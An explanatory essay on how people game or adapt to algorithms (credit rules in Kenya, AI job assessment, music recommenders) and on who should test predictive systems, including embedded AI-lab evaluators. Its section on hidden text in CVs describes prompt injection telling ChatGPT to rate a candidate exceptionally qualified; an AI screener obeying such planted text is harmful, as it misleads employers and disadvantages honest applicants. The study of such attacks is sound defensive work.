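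The method's success with these simulated people is unsurprising because they had the kinds of bias it assumes. Real people may have different biases. In Kenya, participants responded less to deductions than to rewards, but people who weigh losses more heavily than gains should have responded more to deductions. This evidence is also weak, since the app offered few deductions and nobody can send fewer than zero texts. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested real people and found support for biased responses, including responses based on mistaken beliefs about a rule. Its theory implies that such mistakes can help or harm the institution.

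### How the experiment differs from a loan

The stakes in Kenya were small. Payments under disclosed rules averaged less than $4 a week, and no challenge could pay more than about $10. These amounts are similar to the typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, which was $4.80. Participants could keep the money, while borrowers have to repay it, so in one respect participants had a stronger incentive to game the rule than first-time borrowers would. But a borrower who hopes for larger loans later, or who never intends to repay, has much more to gain.

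Time probably matters more. Each challenge lasted six days, and participants usually got a different one the next week. Borrowers can study the same lender's rule for months, share what they learn, or pay someone who has worked it out. Estimates from a single week may therefore overstate the cost of manipulating a rule that stays in use for years. But they could also understate it, because a person might send extra texts for six days and then find it too tiresome to continue. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

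The rules were also unusually simple. A commercial credit model may combine hundreds of inputs in complicated ways, and few applicants could work out how to respond even if the lender published it. Phone use also predicted the targets only weakly, which is another reason for caution. When inputs predict almost nothing, even modest gaming can outweigh the information they contain. A lender with strong evidence, such as several years of repayments, would have more accuracy to lose but might lose a smaller share of it.

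### The dispute over secret rules

Institutions often defend secrecy as protection against gaming, but European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes gaming as a sequence of moves and countermoves. People change the proxies that a model relies on, the institution corrects the model, and people adapt again. The law can encourage or discourage moves on either side, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. If this is right, we can't judge disclosure only by how people first respond to it. A lender that reveals its rule may soon replace it with one that is harder to understand, or that relies on things applicants can't change.

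In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg challenge the usual case for secrecy, arguing that people can game a rule only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know exactly how it works. A borrower who knows that a lender counts late payments, for instance, still can't erase hers. She can pay on time from now on, but that isn't gaming, because it makes her a better borrower.

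In Kenya, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. These percentages count all the estimates, including many too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They suggest that people mostly guessed badly when the rule was secret and that disclosure helped them game it. As a result, the standard rules became much less accurate.

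But how much disclosure matters depends heavily on the input. For 29 of the 64 behaviours, the estimated manipulation cost was above 100, so a payment of one cent per action would change them by less than a hundredth of an action. Telling people that a lender uses one of these inputs would do little to help them game the rule, unless the reward were far larger. Texts sent are at the other end of the range, and a lender that relies on them needs secrecy partly because it chose an input that almost anyone can change.

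Secrecy also gives a lender the least protection against determined fraudsters, the people it should fear most. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the pattern, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An ordinary borrower is unlikely to go to such trouble, so a secret rule may keep honest people from learning how to correct a mistake.

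An institution that claims disclosure would ruin its model could be asked to estimate the damage first. Using only the control and single-behaviour weeks, the researchers predicted that replacing secret standard rules with disclosed robust ones would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later observed. But the same model predicted that disclosing the standard rules would more than double the error, when the actual increase was 23%. A lender could make a forecast like this in good faith and still greatly overstate the damage from disclosure.

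## Job applicants and music listeners who adapt to what they think an algorithm wants

In the Nairobi experiment, participants who were told the rule knew exactly what it rewarded. Most people who deal with an algorithm know only that it exists and have to guess what it rewards. Even a wrong guess can change their behaviour, and with it the data the system receives.

Researchers study how people respond to their guesses about an algorithm by keeping the system fixed, randomly varying what they tell people about it, and comparing how the groups behave. For example, two groups of job applicants might answer the same questions for the same job, but only one group is told that an AI will judge the answers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to what the researchers told them.

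Usage logs can't provide this comparison. Suppose a log records that a listener skipped a ballad after four seconds. She may dislike it, or she may like it but worry that playing it through would bring her ten more. Let P(B | Z, A) be the chance that someone responds to an item Z with behaviour B when she believes the algorithm is A. If people respond only to the item, this chance is the same for every A. But the log doesn't record what the listener believed, or what she would have done if she had believed something else.

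The design is vulnerable to a demand effect. When researchers tell participants what information an algorithm uses, participants may take this as a request and try to comply.

### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. People who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical traits and played down emotion and intuition. The table shows four of the main studies. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more analytical. The effect size is the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

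| Study | Participants | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a job | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| First stage of a two-stage study | 1,138, including a group with no assessor | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

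The first study was the most realistic but provides the weakest evidence. The researchers advertised for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork and invited 1,861 people to apply. In one version of the post, they wrote that an AI would assess applications, and in the other that a human would. Only 354 people applied, so the gap between the two groups could partly reflect who chose to apply rather than how applicants changed their answers. The researchers also couldn't guarantee random assignment on the site.

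The other three studies assigned people at random, but participants had nothing to lose by describing themselves as analytical in an imaginary application. A further study therefore had 1,789 people rank eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, against each other by how well each described them. The researchers truthfully told them that the ranking would decide who joined a research pool.

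The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 when a person would judge the ranking and 16 when an algorithm would, as if one analytical trait had moved up two places. The effect is small, about 0.2 standard deviations.

Some employers tell applicants that an AI handles the early stages and a human makes the final decision. In another ranking study, with 2,330 people, the median was 18 when the assessor was an AI, 20 when it was a human and 19 when the two were combined. Promising a final human decision therefore reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

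### What applicants believe about AI

In the college study, participants rated how strongly they thought their assessor favoured analytical traits. The average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Statistically, this belief accounts for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in how analytically people said they would approach the task. But people may have formed the belief to justify the answers they had given.

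Goergen and colleagues therefore ran two experiments that tried to change the belief. In the first, they asked one group to write down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. That group's median in the ranking task was 20, compared with 18 for people who simply expected an algorithm and 20 for people with a human assessor. In the second, they told one group that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition. That group's median was 21, compared with 19 for the ordinary algorithm group and 20 for the human one.

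Both results support the researchers' explanation, but each has another possible explanation. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to do the writing task, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to follow instructions. In a preliminary test, the second experiment's message only made beliefs about the algorithm match beliefs about a human assessor, yet participants who read it ranked analytical traits lower for the algorithm than for a human. Some of them may have taken the message as a hint about which traits to put first.

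The belief may also fade as people get used to chatbots that discuss feelings. The study with the representative sample found a stronger effect among younger people, but it tested more than a dozen characteristics and only age was significant, so that result could easily be due to chance.

Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require organisations to be open about using AI to assess people. If an employer says only that it uses an AI system, applicants act on whatever they already believe about it. Explaining what the system measures corrects wrong guesses but makes deliberate gaming easier, as disclosure did in Nairobi.

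### Would different people get the job?

In the two-stage study, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. In the first stage, a third of them did so with no mention of an assessment, and their average score was 5.42. Expecting a human assessor raised the average to 5.60, and expecting an AI raised it to 5.85, which is more than twice the increase.

Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer that accepts anyone scoring above 6. They found that 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did.

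This figure probably overstates the effect of the assessor, because people also answer differently from one day to the next. A rough calculation from the reported averages and their spread suggests that even if the assessor had made no difference, 15% to 20% would have passed only on the day of the AI assessment, and a similar number only on the other day. Some participants had the same kind of assessor both times, and the share of them who crossed the pass mark would be a better baseline.

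As with gaming in Nairobi, the harder problem for the employer is that some people may adjust more than others. These studies show that applicants' answers change, but not that employers would hire worse people, because none of them measured job performance. A shift of a quarter to half a standard deviation on a questionnaire is far too small to support de Bellis's claim, in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "our humanity is lost" when people become what they think AI wants.

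### Captions written for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) examines what people produce, not just how they describe themselves. The researchers paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the bonus depended on rank, participants had no reason to expect that a lenient grader would make it easier to earn.

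Whichever grader they had told a writer to expect, the researchers had both ChatGPT and graduate students grade every caption.

| | Writing for ChatGPT | Writing for a graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
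| Average grade from graduate students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The graders disagreed about which group did better overall. Both preferred longer captions, and among captions of equal length, both preferred those written for a person, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Almog and colleagues conclude that AI assessment increases the quantity of work and lowers its quality. But caption length was part of how people responded to the assessor, and an employer receives the captions at their actual length. The graduate students' overall grades were slightly higher for captions written for ChatGPT.

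An extra 100 characters raised the grades that graduate students gave to captions by about one point, and those that ChatGPT gave by only half a point. People who kept their captions short for a graduate student may therefore have misjudged their reader. The researchers suspect they did so because they expected a person to prefer concise writing.

The researchers use pasting as a sign of outside help, but the difference in pasting between the two groups could be due to chance. Most of the pasted text came from 26 people who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. Having about ten more of these people in one group than in the other would produce the whole difference, and random assignment could quite easily split them that unevenly.

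### A music player that chose songs at random

Unlike a job applicant, who may gain from a false impression, a music listener usually wants the algorithm to judge her taste correctly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether listeners also adapt. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a fixed collection whatever the listener did, so the groups differed only in what the researchers had told them.

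Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told one third that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They asked the remaining third to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

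People who heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who heard about listening time. The third group was in between. The information had no detectable effect on average listening time per song. People who heard about listening time varied it more from song to song, as if they were playing favourites for longer and dropping other songs sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

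The promise of recommendations also led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session, three more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and about a fifth less listening time per song. Listeners who skip faster hear more songs in five minutes and have more chances to press a button, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they counted likes and dislikes per song.

Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain most of this. People who heard only about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often than the third group, though their instructions didn't mention those buttons. Those who expected recommendations also used controls such as pause more, though the researchers hadn't mentioned these controls to anyone.

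Information about what the algorithm tracks affected people about equally whether or not they expected recommendations. This fits the argument poorly, because if people adapt to get better recommendations, the information should matter more to those who expect them. People may have been acting out of habits formed on Spotify, or trying to help the researchers after all. The effect of promising people recommendations is better evidence that listeners plan ahead, although the promise may also have made the task more interesting.

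Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. About 47% described doing something similar on real platforms, but this estimate is uncertain. The question included examples of such behaviour, and the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the written answers in ten runs, with widely varying results.

The reasons people gave are the more useful part of the answers. One listener pressed "like" on a song to get more punk music, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. Some used private browsing or separate accounts to keep a friend's choices or an embarrassing search from affecting their recommendations. One person liked and disliked videos more or less at random to be "purposefully unpredictable".

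### Why clicks can mislead a recommender

A recommender that treats every like as a preference would infer that the Blink-182 fan enjoys a song she hates. This may be harmless if it only leads to more punk recommendations. The error is more serious when a platform uses the same data to predict what she would do under a different algorithm.

The theory behind the experiment comes from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), which distinguishes a naive user, who clicks on whatever she likes, from a strategic user, who also considers how each click will affect later recommendations. In the paper's main example, a film platform sorts users into only three kinds: those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedy and those who watch anything. One user likes 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies.

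| | She clicks on every film she likes | She ignores all comedies, even ones she likes |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform infers | She watches anything | She watches only horror |
| What it then recommends | 50% horror, 50% comedy | 99% horror, 1% comedy |
| Chance that she likes the next film | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 79% |

The user hides some of her real preferences, which gets her more films she likes and gets the platform more clicks. Suppose the platform then considers showing fewer films that it classes as toxic, including many of her favourite horror films. She never clicks on comedies, so the platform predicts that the change will reduce its clicks. But she avoided comedies only because of how the old algorithm worked, and she might start clicking on them under the new one. The paper proves that a platform in this position can predict a loss from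 a change that would actually bring a gain.

More detailed modelling can also make recommendations worse. Giving the platform a fourth type of user would normally improve its predictions, but the new type may fit the strategic user's clicks better while leading to recommendations that suit her less. She then loses the signal she was using to get a good feed.

Testing a new algorithm on real users doesn't fully solve the problem. A platform would normally launch the new version if the test showed a rise in likes, but Cen and colleagues point out that people may be pressing "like" more often because the recommendations have got worse and they are trying to correct them. Asking users how satisfied they are would help to distinguish this from a real improvement.

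A platform could switch to a signal that people don't know it collects, such as how fast they scroll, but this works only until they find out. Cen and colleagues propose removing the reason to strategise. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by strategising and can count on some minimum benefit. A platform could move towards this by letting people choose between several algorithms or give feedback directly. For instance, a button for "more from this band, but not this song" would let the Blink-182 fan respond honestly. The case for these remedies is theoretical, and the music-player experiment didn't test them.

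### When adapting is gaming

An applicant who claims to be analytical only because an AI is reading is gaming the system. But most people have both analytical and intuitive strengths, so an applicant who mentions her spreadsheet skills to an AI and her tact to a recruiter may be telling the truth both times. Goergen and colleagues had no independent measure of how analytical anyone was, so their studies can't separate exaggeration from a change of emphasis.

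People who guess wrong about what an algorithm rewards are harder to classify. An event planner who plays down her intuition when assessed by an AI that scores it highly has tried to game the system but hurt her own chances. The employer still ends up with a less accurate picture of her.

Listeners who teach a recommender what they want differ from applicants who exaggerate. A like for a song the listener hates is a false input, but it can make the system's overall estimate of her taste more accurate. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether people would still want to give false inputs if the system already had accurate information about them. The Blink-182 fan would have no need to, while an applicant who exaggerates would have even more reason to.

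### Hidden text in CVs

Some applicants add text to their CVs that screening software reads but a human normally doesn't see. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter who found a line in an engineering candidate's CV telling ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. Stored data are enough to detect this kind of adaptation because the hidden text is in the file.

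*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of roughly 200,000 real CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ contained hidden text aimed at AI. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, reports that the CVs date from July 2019 to December 2025 and that cases of hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The 1% average therefore probably understates how common the practice has become.

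Companies' estimates of how many CVs contain hidden text vary. According to The Independent, the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scanned with a new AI system, but put the overall share in single digits. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated 1%. The companies may define hidden text differently and may have different applicants.

More than 90% of the cases Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction to the AI. Hidden text can also consist of keywords, which may name skills the applicant really has. Kingery adds that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The 1% of CVs with hidden text may therefore include some from honest applicants.

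These figures don't show whether the trick works. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to test its effect on hiring, and humans make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, says such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study didn't measure this.

If hiding text in a CV worked, it would matter even if few applicants did it. If 300 people apply for a job and 1% hide text, those three could take three of the ten places on a shortlist. An employer could check whether it works by running invented CVs through its own screening software, each in two versions that differ only in the hidden text. Because the CVs are invented, no real applicant would lose a place.

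## Who should carry out the testing

Developers, the organisations that use a predictive system, outside evaluators, regulators and the people who deal with the system could all test it, but they differ in what they can see and how much a bad result would harm them. For example, an employer can check whether hidden text in a résumé fools its screening software, but a rejected applicant has no access to the software, and the company that built it may not know how recruiters use its rankings.

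### Developers

Developers can change a system before anyone depends on it, so the faults they find are the easiest to fix. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that Microsoft researchers built for testing at this stage. The developer writes a realistic task and supplies a prototype, which paid online workers use over several sessions. Because the developer can prepare the model's outputs in advance, the test can simulate an update before anyone builds it.

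The researchers tried the method on two email features, recruiting 50 people for each of eight tests. Participants worked for two sessions without the AI, to measure how well they did alone, and then for four sessions with it. One feature flagged messages that mentioned an event. The weak version found half of the events, and half of its flags were right. In the strong version, both figures were 80%.

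People noticed when the detector got worse after two sessions, and they used it less. When it got better, their ratings and use of it did not change to match, although an offline test would have shown a large improvement. "It was wrong so often I just ignored it," one user said.

The other feature ranked search results. A common offline measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right email. An erratic version put the email either first or tenth, for an average of (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55. A steady version always put it about third, for an average of 0.33. People found the right email about equally often with both versions, but those with the erratic one opened more messages. The result may partly reflect who signed up, because these groups had only 37 and 30 people, and another pair of groups differed in ability before the researchers switched the AI on.

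The researchers recruited 400 people and kept data from 313, dropping those who did not finish every session or who did very badly. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it could hide a serious failure, because it would also exclude anyone who gave up on an infuriating feature.

The main weakness is that developers judge their own work. With HINT, they choose the task, the kinds of error and the measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show whether the feature is what users need. They interviewed 13 practitioners at a large software company, nine of whom said they would use HINT. One programme manager thought it risky to release a feature that fewer than 40% of users preferred to working without AI, but the release was hypothetical and nobody's bonus depended on it. A developer who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can always pass, so the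 pass mark should be recorded beforehand.

### Organisations that use the system

A hospital, court or county has records of what happened to people after a prediction, which the developer usually lacks. Researchers at the University of Michigan exposed the weaknesses of the Epic sepsis model. The university's hospital used the model and could look up which patients had developed sepsis. An organisation can also compare the inputs reaching the model with its own source records. Allegheny County found and disclosed the fault in its hotline tool.

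Few organisations have the staff to test these systems well, and many have too few cases. Suppose a clinic scores 500 patients a year and 25 of them have the disease. If the model catches 20 of the 25, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The clinic could easily miss a real fall to 70%. Twenty such clinics together would have 500 patients with the disease and a margin of about 3.5 points, but the pooled average could hide poor results at one clinic with bad lighting or a broken database query.

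Organisations may also prefer not to test their own systems. A county that discovers it has been using wrong scores may face lawsuits from families, and the manager who would order the test is often the one who bought the system. Allegheny's openness is encouraging, but we can't know how many other organisations found a fault and didn't disclose it.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator who neither built nor bought the system has less to lose from a bad result, but getting access is difficult. The researchers in Allegheny and Colorado needed a government's cooperation to obtain records, and an agency that dislikes a finding can refuse the next request.

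Two AI companies made unusually detailed agreements about external testing in late 2026. The agreements cover general-purpose AI models rather than risk scores, but the companies had to settle the same questions about access and publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted more than a finished model to test. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider who sees only the model can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every use or how staff respond to a warning, just as the Thai photographs alone could not show how long the uploads took.

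Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. Syzov (2026) describes METR's terms in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

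| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records, according to the question |
| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
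| What the evaluator can say about a removal | Whether it was justified | How it affects the conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |

Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can ask them to delay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

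The rule about conversations would badly restrict a study of how people use a system. Beede and colleagues learned about slow connections and doubtful doctors by talking to Thai nurses. If the clinics had imposed OpenAI's rule, the researchers would have needed formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing the nurses' complaints. Apollo at least has the right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

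Both agreements are voluntary, so the companies could set the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

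Financial ties can compromise an evaluator even when it has good access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better.

METR's earlier review of Anthropic shows what access can achieve. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.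 Readers could not check this calculation because the evidence stayed confidential. Giving an evaluator access therefore provides the public with a more reliable judgement, but the public still has to take that judgement on trust.

### Users and the people affected

People who deal with a system every day often notice its failures before any evaluator does. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users notice, investigate and publicise harmful behaviour in the systems they use. It argues that users can find problems that formal audits miss, even without knowing how the algorithm works.

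One of their cases is Twitter's automatic photo cropping, which users suspected in 2020 of favouring white faces. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapped the positions and changed the backgrounds to rule out other explanations. Twitter's own tests found a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people and an 8% difference in favour of women over men, and the company largely abandoned the automatic crop.

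The users were right that there was a problem, but their posts couldn't show how large it was, because people share striking examples and ignore dull ones. The test was also unusually easy, since anyone could upload as many pictures as they liked and see the result at once. A loan applicant sees only the decision on their own application, and can't find out what would have happened to someone with the same finances and a different name. Even a large group of people can't report a harm that none of them can see, as when a model wrongly leaves patients out of a care programme they have never heard of.

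A company can also pay people to look for failures. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), tested a model that helped advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the model misclassifies 5% of both hateful and harmless pages. People checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the model had passed as harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

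The researchers instead invited online workers to submit pages that would fool the model. Workers earned a cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the model got wrong. The bonus rose with the model's confidence in its wrong answer, because a company can have a human check low-confidence answers but has no reason to check the rest.

When people are paid to find a model's failures, some can be expected to game the payment, and the researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers mostly found harmless pages that the model had flagged, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and claimed that the model was wrong about all of them. The researchers therefore set separate tasks for the two kinds of error and had trusted reviewers check the answers.

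| Share of pages that exposed an error | Paid search | Sample spread across confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | More than 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors from the paid search were pages that the model had classified as harmless with complete confidence, while the errors in the ordinary sample were mostly near misses. A second model could learn to recognise the errors from the paid search, so they followed patterns. But that model was little help with the errors from the ordinary sample, so the two methods seem to find different problems.

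Because the workers were looking for failures, these percentages measure how productive each search was, not how often the model fails in use. The method also tests the model without an operator, and it suits web pages, which anyone can find and submit, far better than medical records or child-abuse reports. For those, the nearest equivalent would be to pay nurses or caseworkers for well-documented examples of a confident score that turned out wrong.

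### What regulators require

A regulator can demand records that a company would not give a user or a university. But regulators seldom run tests themselves, so the value of this power depends on which tests they require. The European Union and New York City have taken different approaches.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the work between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. For high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, a provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

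The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also has rules for testing a high-risk system in real conditions before its release, which apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The provider needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts or decides. This condition is easy to meet for a loan but much harder for a report of child abuse, because a missed investigation can't be undone.

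Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

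Neither law requires testing a system together with the people who use it. Under the AI Act, a provider can test in real conditions or rely on stored data. Monitoring after release will include real users, but a provider could track the model's accuracy for years without comparing users' overrides with outcomes. A New York audit uses past results or test data and examines only the tool's output, so the impact ratio would not change if recruiters ignored the tool's recommendations for women and followed them for men.

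Compliance in New York also appears to be low. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

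In a 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement was also weak. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates can't complain about a tool if they don't know it ranked them.

### Regulating the person and the machine as one system

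The New York law treats human judgement as a reason not to regulate a tool. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that this is a mistake. Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's errors often require a human to take part in the decision, assuming that this will combine the strengths of people and machines. The three legal scholars call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine working together create problems that neither would have alone, such as a bad handover or misplaced trust.

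They recommend that lawmakers first decide what role the person should serve. Someone whose job is to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains the decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but may not need the power to change it. Others are there to treat people with dignity, preserve a job or take the blame. Evaluators also need to know the person's role, because comparing overrides with outcomes is a fair way to test someone who corrects errors, but not someone whose task is to explain decisions.

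Lawmakers should regulate the whole arrangement, including the screen, the training and the workplace. Crootof and colleagues give the example of doctors who must consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution. Training doctors to spot the model's mistakes would achieve little while that threat remains.

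American safety law already works this way in some fields. Federal rules require designers of automatic train controls to limit how much information a driver has to process, keep the driver involved and prevent over-reliance on the machine. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience. Manufacturers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. Neither the AI Act nor Local Law 144 requires a test that involves people.

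The comparison has limits, as Crootof and colleagues acknowledge. Trains and medical devices can kill people, which justifies expensive regulation by specialist agencies. The train rules even limit a display to seven colours. Rules that precise would be premature for risk scores, since staff in Colorado and Northampton responded so differently to similar tools. Writing down assumptions would be useful anywhere. If Allegheny County had recorded that it expected workers to catch scores that were far too low, it would have known what to check after the launch.

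The three scholars used a 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The draft made providers responsible for the design and required users to do little more than follow the instructions, so nobody was responsible for the human and machine together. The final Act partly fixes this by requiring deployers to choose trained people with real authority, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether those people improve the decisions.

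### Consent and the risk of harm

Tests with people can harm them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues (2020), in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough*, discuss this problem using the example of facial recognition at a building entrance, where a guard decides what to do when the software finds no match. The ideal study would follow real guards for a long time, but it could expose visitors to wrongful treatment. The researchers therefore recommend starting with simulations.

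Simulations have their own faults. Volunteers lack a guard's training and have no job or personal safety at stake. Researchers often use photographs of celebrities or politicians, which are higher quality than images from a camera by the door. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that even minor changes to the screen altered how participants behaved. A simulation can show that a design is dangerous, but a good result only justifies moving on to a careful real-world test.

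Several precautions make the real-world test safer. An evaluator can first run the model on live cases without showing anyone the output, which would expose missing inputs without putting the people being scored at risk. Specialists can also check every result, as they did in the Thai accuracy study. A randomised trial is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the score helps. It needs a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly being harmed.

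The people with the most at stake often cannot consent freely. A parent suspected of abuse may think that refusing will look bad. If some parents refuse, those who remain may differ from the families the tool will eventually score. Asking for consent also tells people that an algorithm is involved, which can change their behaviour, as it did with job applicants. Ethics committees can waive individual consent when the risk is low and the study would otherwise be impracticable, but then somebody independent should represent the families when the committee decides.

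The operators are also research subjects. A hotline worker who thinks her manager will count her overrides may simply follow the score, which would ruin the test and remove a safeguard. An outside evaluator can reduce that fear by keeping names private and giving managers only group results. This is also fairer, because one person's record is usually too short to distinguish poor judgement from bad luck.

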